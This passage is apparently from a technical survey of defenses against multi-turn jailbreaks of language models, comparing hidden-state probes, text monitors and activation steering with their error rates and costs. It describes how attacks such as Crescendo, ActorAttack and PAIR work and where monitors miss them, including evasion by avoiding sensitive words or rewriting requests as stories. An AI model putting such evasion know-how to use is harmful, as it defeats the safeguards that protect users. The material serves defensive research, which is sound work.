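For 95 percent confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 1 percent, this comes to 299 conversations, and for a limit of 0.1 percent it comes to 2,995. Many turns from the same few conversations can't replace separate conversations. In a test with web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration, too few even for a 10 percent limit. The procedure therefore set no threshold, although the ROC-AUC was 0.87. An alarm that never fires would have had a false-positive rate of zero, which could easily be mistaken for success.

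Choosing the probe with the higher ROC-AUC can mean choosing the worse trigger. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao retrained a probe with an objective that counted only performance at low false-positive rates. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant for 10 percent false alarms, detection rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent and false alarms fell. With a 5 percent target, the same approach made detection much worse, so it isn't a reliable fix.

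None of these tests involved gradual jailbreaks, and Gao doesn't conclude that probes in general fail. On two other tasks, detectors that combined hidden states with text caught 64 and 72 percent of positive cases at the 5 percent setting. The results still mean that LAD and similar detectors must be tested with a fixed threshold on new, independent conversations before anyone can judge how well they work as triggers.

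### The turn that completes the harm

A trigger also has to fire at the right time. Steering at the first harmless-looking question spoils an ordinary conversation, while steering after the harmful answer is useless. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, define the right time as the closure turn. This is the first turn at which delivering the reply would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful goal $g$:

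$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

Here $x_t$ contains the conversation so far, the new message and the model's draft reply, and Suff equals 1 if a capable person could now achieve the goal. A harmless conversation has no closure turn. In the hotel example, the closure turn is the fourth, because the reply reveals which suite the speaker has. If the chatbot had told the user to ask at reception, the same four messages would not have reached closure.

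LAD takes its reading before the model replies, so it can at best predict that the reply will complete the harm. A designer could have the model draft a reply first, check it, and steer only a second attempt, but every alarm would require generating an extra reply.

To train a monitor for this task, Shen and colleagues built a data set of 16,000 conversations on chemistry and cybersecurity, half of them attacks. They started from 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests and generated 20 conversations from each. An automated attacker questioned GPT-5.2, backtracked after a refusal and stopped when another model judged that the attacker had enough information. The harmless conversations use much of the same technical vocabulary as the attacks. The researchers kept all conversations from one request in the same part of the data, which prevented near-copies from appearing in both training and testing.

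The monitor, TurnGate, is a fine-tuned version of the small language model Qwen3-4B that reads only the text, not hidden states. Shen and colleagues trained it first on labels for each turn, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for passing turns before closure and blocking at closure, and penalized it for blocking too early or too late. When TurnGate blocks, the user gets a refusal instead of the draft reply and the conversation ends.

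On new requests, TurnGate stopped 82.3 percent of attacks before the user received the completing reply. It blocked 41.4 percent exactly at the closure turn and 40.9 percent earlier, and missed the remaining 17.7 percent. It also wrongly blocked 16.6 percent of harmless conversations. Those conversations were designed to resemble attacks, so the rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower, but a chemistry student's questions may look a lot like this test set.

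The reported scores imply that the early blocks came on average 46 percent of the way to closure. Blocking an attack early does no harm in itself, but it suggests that the monitor reacts to something other than a completed capability. A harmless user who opened with the same questions would presumably be refused too.

The kind of label again made a large difference. When Shen and colleagues trained the same small model with one label per conversation, it missed only 8.9 percent of attacks but blocked 39.1 percent of harmless conversations. Kulkarni saw a similar rise in false alarms after giving every turn of an attack the same label. A trigger for gradual attacks needs training data that marks when the conversation becomes dangerous.

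TurnGate did worse on subjects outside its training data. After training only on chemistry, it missed 50.3 percent of the cybersecurity attacks. After training only on cybersecurity, it missed 41.2 percent of the chemistry attacks and blocked 26.1 percent of the harmless chemistry conversations.

It was also weaker against an attacker who could keep trying. In live tests, the automated attacker succeeded on 26 percent of the requests after one round of five attempts and on just under 68 percent after five rounds. The chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts, just as the chance of a false alarm grows over many turns. If the rounds were independent, a 26 percent chance in each would give about 78 percent overall. Ending one conversation does little good if the attacker can immediately start another, and latched steering would have the same weakness if it lasted only for the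 current conversation.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one middle layer at every token, so they have to combine scores over tokens instead of turns, and the same kinds of rule apply. With $x_j$ for the hidden state of token $j$ and $n$ for the number of tokens, the simplest probe takes the mean:

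$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

The smoothed version keeps the same trained weights $w$, computes an exponential average of the token scores with $\alpha = 0.5$ and takes its highest value. An attention probe first passes each hidden state through a small neural network, then takes a weighted average in which the probe itself learns which tokens should count most. For a fourth design, MultiMax, the researchers replaced that average with the highest-scoring token. It has several scoring vectors $v_h$, called heads, and adds up their maxima, where $y_j$ is the processed state of token $j$:

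$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

The researchers selected the rolling probe for further tests. It computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. A short harmful passage can therefore stand out in a long input, but a single token has less influence than in MultiMax.

The table gives the error rates on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, along with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

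| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Smoothed, then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Rolling | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

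The long inputs were often close to a million tokens, mostly computer code. Averaging over that much text dilutes a short harmful request, and the mean probe missed nearly all of them. Taking the maximum tends to cause false alarms instead, because more tokens give more chances for a high score. The rolling probe did reasonably well on both kinds of long input, even though it was trained only on shorter ones. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs gave a similar overall result but took 22 times as much compute.

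The multi-turn results are less encouraging, and some of the errors may come from the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues trained on multi-turn conversations but set each threshold on short prompts. They also weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A threshold set on multi-turn conversations might have given the smoothed probe fewer false alarms but more misses.

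The harmless multi-turn test set also seems to contain only 61 conversations, since all its published false-positive rates are multiples of 1/61. If so, the attention probe and MultiMax each flagged two. By Gao's formula, a set that size is just large enough to certify a 5 percent limit. The attacks were synthetic and ended in openly malicious requests, so they may have been easier to detect than a Crescendo attack whose last message still looks harmless.

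The researchers then combined a probe with a larger classifier, using two thresholds. The system accepts inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and lets a Gemini model decide the rest. When about 8 percent of inputs went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. One setting did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars overlap for most settings, and the larger model's labels can't be assumed correct, since it wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless multi-turn conversations.

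Google has since deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that when a probe fires, the system can run a "misuse mitigation" instead of continuing, but they don't specify what the mitigation is. They also warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests as stories, the rolling probe missed 42 percent of them.

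### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's system goes further toward a complete trigger. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors the exchange as the model writes, using hidden states from the model's layers and smoothing the scores with an exponential average. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange. This classifier is a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision uses both scores, before the step that squashes them into probabilities:

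$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic ran the system on live traffic in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so the second stage cleared about 99 percent of the escalations. If one query in 10,000 were an attack, at most 100 of the 500 flags could be correct. In that best case, there would be four false alarms for every correct flag, far fewer than the roughly 270 in the single-stage example.

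The system needed about one fortieth of the compute of an earlier design in which a fine-tuned language model read every exchange. Using the probe instead of a small language model as the first stage cut compute roughly eightfold. The rest of the saving came from newer models, a more efficient pipeline, and running the compute-heavy classifier only on suspicious exchanges. The probe adds almost no compute because it reads hidden states the model has already computed.

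Training the probe raised the same problem as training on gradual attacks, since each label covered a whole exchange. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe toward a score of 0.5 for that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving the most weight to the positions where the probe's smoothed score was highest:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

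Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the average score over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without much penalty, even if harm follows. A similar loss might help a multi-turn detector learn from whole-conversation labels, though Shen and colleagues' results suggest that labels for each turn work better where they exist.

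Professional testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got sufficiently detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions. The earlier design, which used more compute, had two in 226,000 attempts. These counts are too low to establish that the newer system is more robust, but they give no sign that using less compute made it less safe. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, so the results don't measure how early the probe detects a gradual attack.

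The system escalates when the probe fires and blocks the output when the combined score is high enough, but it never changes the hidden states. Blocking keeps any further harmful text from the user, while a steered model goes on writing and may still give a harmful answer if the steering is too weak. After a false alarm, the user can see a refusal and rephrase the question, but may not notice that steering has made an answer vaguer or less accurate. The 0.05 percent figure therefore gives some idea of how rarely a steering defense with this trigger would intervene, but not of how much damage each mistaken intervention would do.

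The two approaches could be combined, with a second classifier checking each alarm before steering begins. Generation would have to pause for that check, or the model would output unsteered text in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues suggest feeding classifier signals directly into the model's sampling, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Probes that react to keywords

Anthropic's training method gives the highest-scoring positions the most influence, so a few technical terms can dominate the result. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that such probes raise false alarms when experts use sensitive terms in harmless discussions. They attribute the false alarms to how scores are combined, not just to the choice of examples, because Anthropic's data already contained many harmless examples from the same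 fields.

Their solution has two parts. During training, the score of an exchange is the average of its eight highest-scoring windows, each 16 tokens long, instead of a sum dominated by the highest one:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_8} \bar{z}_t$$

where $\mathcal{T}_8$ contains the positions of those windows. They also add a penalty for uneven scores among the suspicious windows of harmless exchanges, which discourages isolated spikes. When they applied the penalty to harmful exchanges too, performance usually fell. A harmful conversation can contain a request in one place and further details much later, so its evidence is naturally uneven.

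With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless exchanges, He and colleagues report detecting 35.55 percent more attacks, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes. The baseline already had a ROC-AUC of 0.974, so here too a nearly perfect ranking left much room for improvement at a usable threshold.

The method may not require evidence from several places. The windows move forward one token at a time, so a single extreme token can raise the scores of 16 windows, and all eight of the highest-scoring windows could contain that token. The penalty should make this less likely in harmless exchanges. On chemical-weapons data, averaging the top windows and adding the penalty each slightly improved results on all three models tested, although the gains for Llama 3.1 8B were within the variation between runs.

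In some cases, it mattered more which internal values the probe read. On the chemical data, probes that read the MLP output did better than probes that read the hidden state after the layer had added that output to the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 12 percentage points on a version of ROC-AUC that emphasizes low false-positive rates. Most of the multi-turn detectors, including LAD, read the combined hidden state and might improve if they used MLP outputs.

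The improved probe still raised false alarms in long conversations between experts, where technical language continues for many turns. Requiring more evidence doesn't help much if a harmless discussion keeps supplying it, and a cumulative sum over turns would have the same problem. A gradual attacker, however, can avoid the sensitive words, as the hotel guest does. Although He and colleagues didn't test attackers who know about the probe, they expect that one could weaken the signal by surrounding a request with harmless text.

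## Comparison with monitors that read the text of the conversation

Anthropic's system uses a probe to pick out suspicious exchanges and a second model to read them. A designer could also trigger steering with a text monitor instead of a probe, because only the steering itself requires access to the hidden states. Several text monitors from 2026 stop or detect many multi-turn attacks. But none of the studies described here compares one with a hidden-state probe on the same live attacks and harmless traffic, so it is unclear which makes the better trigger.

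### What hidden states can add

A model computes its hidden states from its weights and the text in its context. Two users who send the same messages and receive the same replies therefore produce the same hidden states, whatever they intend. If a hotel guest who wants a quiet suite and a stalker have the same conversation word for word, no probe can tell them apart. Write $Y$ for the user's intent, $T$ for the transcript and $H$ for the hidden states. For a given model,

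$$P(Y \mid T, H) = P(Y \mid T).$$

Someone who has a transcript of everything the model reads, including the developer's instructions, can learn nothing more about the user from the hidden states. This holds even when the model's replies are sampled randomly, because the transcript includes the sampled words.

If a probe detects harmful intent better than a text monitor, the text monitor must be reading less of the conversation or making poorer use of it. Real monitors often do both, so a probe may well do better in practice. But its advantage has to come from reusing computation the model has already done, or from revealing how this particular model will respond.

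Reusing the model's work mainly saves computation, as it did in Anthropic's system. The saving is smaller when the text monitor is small, and two of the monitors below have fewer than 300 million weights. But a probe can also inherit the model's mistakes. During successful Crescendo attacks, Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe mostly classified the model's hidden states as harmless. A separately trained text monitor might fail on different conversations, which is a reason to combine the two.

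A model's response depends on its weights, which aren't in the transcript. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026) reports that ActorAttack succeeded on 60.0 percent of harmful requests with GPT-4o but only 20.0 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A text monitor gives the same conversation the same score whichever model is answering, unless its designers adjust it for each model. A probe could detect the difference, so the system could avoid steering when the model was about to refuse anyway.

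A text monitor can also check how the model responds by waiting for a draft reply, as TurnGate does, so hidden states are most useful for predicting the response before the model writes it. Training a probe to make this prediction requires examples labeled by what the monitored model did. LAD's synthetic conversations don't provide these labels, because another model wrote the replies. LAD probably learned a property of the text, which a text monitor could learn too.

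### The neural barrier function

Hu, Robey and Liu built a filter that keeps a running state of the conversation but computes it from text embeddings instead of the chat model's hidden states. It works in four steps.

1. An embedding model turns the user's message at turn $k$ into a vector $u_k$.
2. A small network $f$ updates the dialogue state, $x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k)$, which starts at zero. During training, another network has to predict the embedding of the chatbot's reply from this state, so the state has to retain what matters for the reply.
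3. A third network estimates how a judge would score the coming reply on a scale from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as unsafe.
4. The filter subtracts the probability of the most likely safe score from the probability of the unsafe score:

$$h(x_{k-1}, u_k) = p(5) - \max_{y \in \{1,2,3,4\}} p(y)$$

A negative $h$ means that a safe reply is more likely than an unsafe one. The system blocks the message when $h + \eta \ge 0$, where $\eta$ is a safety margin. If the network assigns a probability of 0.30 to the unsafe score and 0.45 to the most likely safe score, then $h$ is −0.15, and the chatbot receives the message if $\eta$ is less than 0.15.

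The name "barrier function" comes from control theory, where engineers use such functions to keep a robot or vehicle out of dangerous states. Here, the function takes the worst query that the user could reasonably send next:

$$\phi_k(x) = \max_{u} h(x, u) + \eta$$

If $\phi_k$ is negative, no such query should produce an unsafe reply. Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if $\phi_k$ is negative now and would still be negative after the worst next query. The proof assumes that the learned predictor is right about every reasonable query, which is a strong assumption for a small network. The worst-case query is used only in the theory and in training, where queries from automated attacks stand in for it. In use, the filter computes $h$ only for the message the user actually sent.

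In one Crescendo attack, a user who wanted instructions for a bank robbery asked about heist films. The first question scored −0.5567. At the sixth turn, the user asked for a complete heist plan, and the system blocked the request because it scored 0.0002. The user then asked for an example from a film, and the system allowed that request, which scored −0.0009.

Hu and colleagues call this "safety steering", but it only filters queries and leaves the chat model's hidden states alone. The same filter can therefore protect any chatbot, including closed models such as GPT-4o. However, the dialogue state never includes the chatbot's actual replies, so in the hotel conversation the filter would not receive the answer that there are two suites.

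Hu and colleagues trained the filter on conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested it on other models. The table gives attack success rates without and with the filter, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that were refused. Opposite-day is another multi-turn attack.

| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
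| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 32.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% → 11.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% | 25.0% → 13.5% | 3.5% → 7.4% |

The filter stops most ActorAttack conversations, but it is much weaker against Crescendo, especially with Claude. All three attacks also supplied training data.

The XSTest figures understate the number of false alarms on some ordinary questions. GPT-4o's score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell from 87.0 to 62.7 percent with $\eta = 0.001$, the setting used for it in the table. Hu and colleagues counted every blocked question as wrong, so the filter must have blocked about 28 percent of the questions that GPT-4o would have answered correctly. With $\eta = 0$, it blocked only about 2 percent of them, but Crescendo succeeded 48.5 percent of the time. This small change in $\eta$ has a large effect because many of the filter's scores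 lie just below zero, as the heist example shows. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to exam questions that were unlike the training data and came without context. They recommend $\eta = 0.0005$ instead.

They also tested what they call an adaptive attack, which generated three versions of each Crescendo query and sent the one with the highest $h$. The success rate against the filtered GPT-3.5 Turbo barely changed, from 43.0 to 43.5 percent. But an attacker trying to evade the filter would send the version with the lowest $h$, so this result is weak evidence that the filter is robust.

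*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with the barrier function in place. Two succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, and two others only 7.5 percent. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, though. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of turns, the number of retries and the choice of judge substantially changed the ranking of five multi-turn attacks.

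### A detector that encodes each turn separately

A text monitor can join the whole conversation into one long input, but the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length. For 24 turns of 256 tokens, each layer would compare nearly 38 million pairs of tokens, versus about 1.6 million if the monitor encoded each turn separately. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler built a detector that encodes turns separately and described it in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*.

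An encoder with 278 million weights reads each turn, along with a marker for who wrote it, and produces a summary vector for the turn and a vector for each token. A second, smaller network attends to all the summary vectors at once, so it can relate an early question to a later one. It can also look up individual tokens when a summary leaves out an important phrase. The detector keeps at most the last 24 turns and 256 tokens of each, so it may miss material that the chat model still has in its context.

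The test set contained 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. The strongest competing monitor was Claude Opus 4.7, which classified the same conversations.

| Monitor | Jailbreaks detected | Harmless conversations flagged | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.939 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.869 |

The detector's F1 was 0.07 higher than Claude's, and it produced half as many false positives. The real gap in F1 may be larger, because Claude's reported precision of 90.6 percent and its detection rate in the table imply an F1 of 0.84, not the reported 0.869.

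The test favors the specialized detector, just as LAD's comparison with ready-made filters favored LAD. Hu, Salih and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, many from the same public collections as the test set, while Claude received no such training. They removed duplicates and near-duplicates of the openings and endings, but this doesn't remove similarities of style within a collection.

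When the researchers averaged the turn summaries instead of relating the turns to one another, detection fell to 75.6 percent and false positives rose to 4.6 percent. This fits the earlier evidence that averaging dilutes the signal from a harmful turn.

But all of these conversations were recorded or synthetic, and the detector read each one up to the last user message before classifying it. Hu, Salih and colleagues define a measure of early detection but report only results for whole conversations. In the training data, a conversation counts as a jailbreak if any reply contains harmful content, even a reply before the last user message. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing harm that has already happened, when it is too late for steering to prevent it.

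### Judges, session signals and written reasoning

*THRD* prompts a language model to act as three judges. One rates the current message from 1 to 5, another checks the history for escalation, and the third checks whether the previous reply could help with later harm. The system adds the warnings from the history and the reply to the current rating, but gives them less weight when that rating is higher. In live tests on two small models, two automated attacks succeeded between 0.2 and 4.0 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 100 percent without a defense. The judges added about 15 to 22 seconds per turn, which would be impractical for most chatbots. A probe that needs little compute could save much of that time.

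Some of that protection comes from refusing every turn after the first refusal. Without this rule, the attack success rate in one test rose from 1.6 to 5.2 percent. The rule's effect on harmless users is unknown because the over-refusal test used single prompts, which have no later turns to refuse.

The conversational risk accumulation framework in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* replaces general judges with three narrower signals, which measure how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose, how much sensitive information it has collected, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often. A small network trained on synthetic conversations combines these signals and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.919 on 972 conversations, including 750 human-written attacks. On the same conversations, Qwen3Guard, a ready-made text classifier not trained on the framework's data, reached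 0.997, and Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695.

The harmless conversations came from a different collection than the attacks, so topic differences may have made the task easier. Even so, the gap between the two ready-made classifiers matters for any comparison with probes, because outperforming a weak baseline, such as Llama Guard in Sheta and colleagues' test, doesn't show that hidden states are better than text.

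With TRACE, the chat model does the monitoring itself. Miah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write a short assessment before every reply. In it, the model lists signs of manipulation, scores a harmless and a harmful reading of the user's intent, and then decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. The average success rate across the seven live attacks fell from 74.9 to 14.5 percent. The model fully complied with 93.3 percent of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, about the same as before.

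TRACE falls between an internal monitor and a text monitor. Like a probe, it uses the chat model's own processing of the conversation, but it outputs text that the model can act on and a person can check. The text adds about 250 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and about 520 during attacks. The cautious answer also resembles what a steering defense would try to produce when it redirects the model without a full refusal.

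### How far the comparison goes

Miah and colleagues ran TRACE and six other defenses against the same live attacks and harmless prompts, but none of those defenses reads hidden states. The LAD attacks in the hierarchical detector's test set don't allow a direct comparison either, because the main results pool them with attacks from many other sources, and LAD's own published rates are for different conversations.

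Kramár and colleagues made the closest comparison, testing probes and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same recorded inputs. But on multi-turn conversations, the rolling probe and Flash were at different points in the trade-off between misses and false alarms, so the results don't establish which is more accurate.

The results from Google and Anthropic support the claim that probes need less compute than text monitors much better than they support the claim that probes detect more attacks. A text monitor is easier to use with a closed model, or in a service that switches between models, because it doesn't need access to hidden states or a new detector for each model.

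To find out whether hidden states also improve detection, researchers would have to train a probe and a strong text monitor on the same labeled conversations and set both to the same false-positive rate on real traffic. They would then need to run live attacks against each separately, because attackers adapt to the defense they face, and record which attacks succeed on the unprotected model. If the probe predicts those successes before the model replies and the text monitor doesn't, the probe is detecting information about the model that the text monitor doesn't. If both do equally well, the probe's main advantage is that it needs less compute.

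## Experiments that steer the model during a multi-turn attack

A trigger helps only if the steering it starts can stop the attack. In *Constitutional Adapters* (September 2026), Lowet and Kurzeja tested several kinds of steering against live Crescendo and ActorAttack conversations. They left the steering on throughout, so the results didn't depend on a trigger detecting the attack. Steering along an ordinary refusal direction helped little. A newer method did much better, but Crescendo still succeeded on about three quarters of the harmful goals against its best version.

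### Training without harmful requests

Lowet and Kurzeja first built their steering from examples of successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, but it worked poorly on new attacks. They then switched to training material that contained no harmful requests. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. Most were stories about an AI character, and the rest were conversations in which an assistant gives advice on a dilemma. Claude Opus 5 also wrote a control set of similar size and style, based on an invented handbook that covers careful work and has no ethical content.

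The researchers trained a small add-on for the model on each set and call the first one a constitution object. They then subtracted the control add-on from it to get a difference object, also called a constitutional adapter. The subtraction is meant to remove what both sets teach, such as tone and format, and keep the principles.

An add-on can change either the model's weights or its hidden states. The weight version is a LoRA, a pair of small matrices whose product changes a larger weight matrix $W$. With $C$ for the constitution set, $K$ for the control set and $\alpha$ for the strength, the difference object gives

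$$W' = W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K).$$

This version can be made stronger or weaker while the model is in use, but it isn't activation steering.

### Reading one direction and writing another

The version that changes hidden states is ReLU steering. At each layer $\ell$ and token $t$, it applies

$$h_t^\ell \leftarrow h_t^\ell + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_\ell \cdot h_t^\ell + b_\ell)\,v_\ell.$$

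The rule measures the hidden state along one learned direction, $w_\ell$, and adds a multiple of another, $v_\ell$. $b_\ell$ determines where the steering starts. If the expression inside the ReLU is −0.4, the rule adds nothing. At 0.6, it adds $0.6\,\alpha v_\ell$, and at 2 it adds $2\,\alpha v_\ell$. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds the same amount to every token.

For the difference object, the system computes both additions from the same hidden state and uses only their difference:

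$$h_t^\ell \leftarrow h_t^\ell + \alpha\,\big[f_\ell^C(h_t^\ell) - f_\ell^K(h_t^\ell)\big],$$

where $f_\ell(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_\ell \cdot h + b_\ell)\,v_\ell$ for each training set.

This rule is closer to steering of variable strength than to a detector of growing harmful intent. It has a trigger only in the narrow sense that it adds nothing while the reading is negative. Lowet and Kurzeja didn't train it to turn on for harmful requests and stay off otherwise. Every gate starts open, and training penalizes any gate that barely opens over a whole document, even though none of the documents is an attack. The rule also works separately at each token and keeps no running total, so earlier turns affect it only through what attention has already mixed into the hidden state.

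### Results against live attacks

The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Another language model played the attacker and wrote each message in response to Qwen's replies. The table gives the attack success rates, calculated by subtracting the reported gains from the unsteered rates. The rates for the constitution and difference objects are averages over three training runs.

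| Defense | What it changes | Crescendo | ActorAttack | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.2% | 95.0% | – |
| Safety instructions | The prompt | 96.0% | 90.1% | 4.1 |
| Refusal direction | Hidden states | 90.9% | 88.1% | 7.6 |
| Constitution object | Hidden states | 86.3% | 76.4% | 15.8 |
| Constitution object | Weights | 88.6% | 77.0% | 14.3 |
| Difference object | Hidden states | 83.9% | 51.0% | 29.7 |
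| Difference object | Weights | 75.3% | 58.8% | 30.1 |

Lowet and Kurzeja summarize these gains as about 15 points for constitution objects and 30 for difference objects. The averages are nearly the same for hidden states and weights, but the difference object that changes hidden states does better against ActorAttack, and the one that changes weights does better against Crescendo.

The results for hidden states also varied widely between training runs. Against Crescendo, the three difference objects gained 3.5, 14.3 and 28.2 points, although they started from identical values and used the same settings. The weakest did worse than the plain refusal direction, which gained 8.3 points. A designer would therefore have to train several and test each one against live attacks.

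Steering along the refusal direction worked much better against repeated single-turn attempts. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting one prompt, and each version is sent to the target in a new conversation. Steering cut PAIR's success rate from 44.3 to 3.7 percent. It also cut the success rate of an attack that tries 75 random variations of a prompt from 76.1 to 24.3 percent.

Adding a vector along the refusal direction was weak in conversations, although Xu and colleagues found that it can restore refusals in selected single prompts. A possible reason is that the direction comes from the contrast between openly harmful and harmless prompts, and may not fit a request that has become harmful gradually. In Qwen3.5-4B, the directions that ReLU steering learned were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, so its better protection evidently didn't come from pushing harder in the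 same direction.

Lowet and Kurzeja also tested the defenses on long inputs by putting up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system's instructions and a single-message jailbreak. Safety instructions became less effective as the inserted text got longer, and eventually the model did worse with them than without them. Steering at every token kept working. This is an advantage over instructions in a long conversation, though the harmful request was still a single message.

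### The cost of always-on steering

The unsteered model refused 5.0 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, with a partial refusal counted as half. Steering with the refusal direction raised this to 15.1 percent. The difference objects raised it to about 26 percent when they changed hidden states and about 24 percent when they changed weights. This defense would annoy many users with harmless requests.

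The difference objects also made the model worse at tool use and coding. It originally scored 78.3 percent on a tool-use test and 45.8 percent on a coding test. The versions that change hidden states lowered these scores by about 13 and 8 points, and the versions that change weights lowered them by about 14 and 21. The refusal direction lowered each score by less than 2 points.

Some of the extra protection may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. Among the interventions that change hidden states, the one with the largest gain against Crescendo also raised XSTest refusals the most, by 31.5 points, while the one with the smallest gain raised them by 11.3 points.

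To allow for this, Lowet and Kurzeja varied the steering strength and compared protection with compliance on harmless prompts. Against the multi-turn attacks, the version that changes weights gave a better trade-off than the refusal direction at every strength tested. The version that changes hidden states protected better only at full strength or above, where it also refused more harmless requests. The evidence for a better trade-off is therefore stronger for changing weights than for changing hidden states.

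The effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent in models of up to 8 billion parameters from three other families. The tests didn't include attackers who could inspect the add-on and optimize against it.

Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a monitor could raise $\alpha$ for a session with persistent jailbreak attempts. This would turn their method into a triggered defense, and harmless users would get strong steering only after a false alarm. They didn't test this combination.

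### Limiting drift away from the assistant

A simpler rule is to steer only as far as a fixed limit. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues compared a model's hidden states as it played many characters and found a direction along which its usual assistant persona differs from the others. The position of the hidden states along this direction measures persona drift, or how far the model moves from its usual persona over a conversation. Drift was common when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own nature.

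Their method, activation capping, acts when the hidden state has moved too far from the assistant end. If $v$ is the assistant direction with length 1 and $\tau$ is the limit, the rule is

$$h' = h + \mathrm{ReLU}(\tau - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

With a limit of 3, a state that reads 2.2 gets an addition of $0.8v$, which brings it back to 3. A state that reads 3.5 doesn't change. This rule is ReLU steering with $w = -v$, $b = \tau$ and $\alpha = 1$. The rule can't push the state past the limit, whereas CAST adds a vector of fixed size whenever its condition is met.

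Capping made models more stable in conversations that tend to cause drift and under jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. But a gradual jailbreak doesn't have to change the persona. The hotel chatbot can remain a polite, helpful assistant while it reveals where the speaker is staying. In that case, the projection might never pass the limit, and capping would do nothing.

### A gate based on refusal

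Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, designed a clearer on/off trigger. Before the reply begins, the system compares the last token's hidden state with a refusal vector at each of the $L$ layers and averages the results:

$$s_{\text{ref}}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos\big(h^l(x),\, v_{\text{ref}}^l\big).$$

Steering begins if the average is above zero. The refusal vector is the mean state for harmful prompts the model refused minus the mean state for harmful prompts it answered. Since both sets of prompts are harmful, the vector should mostly reflect refusal rather than topic.

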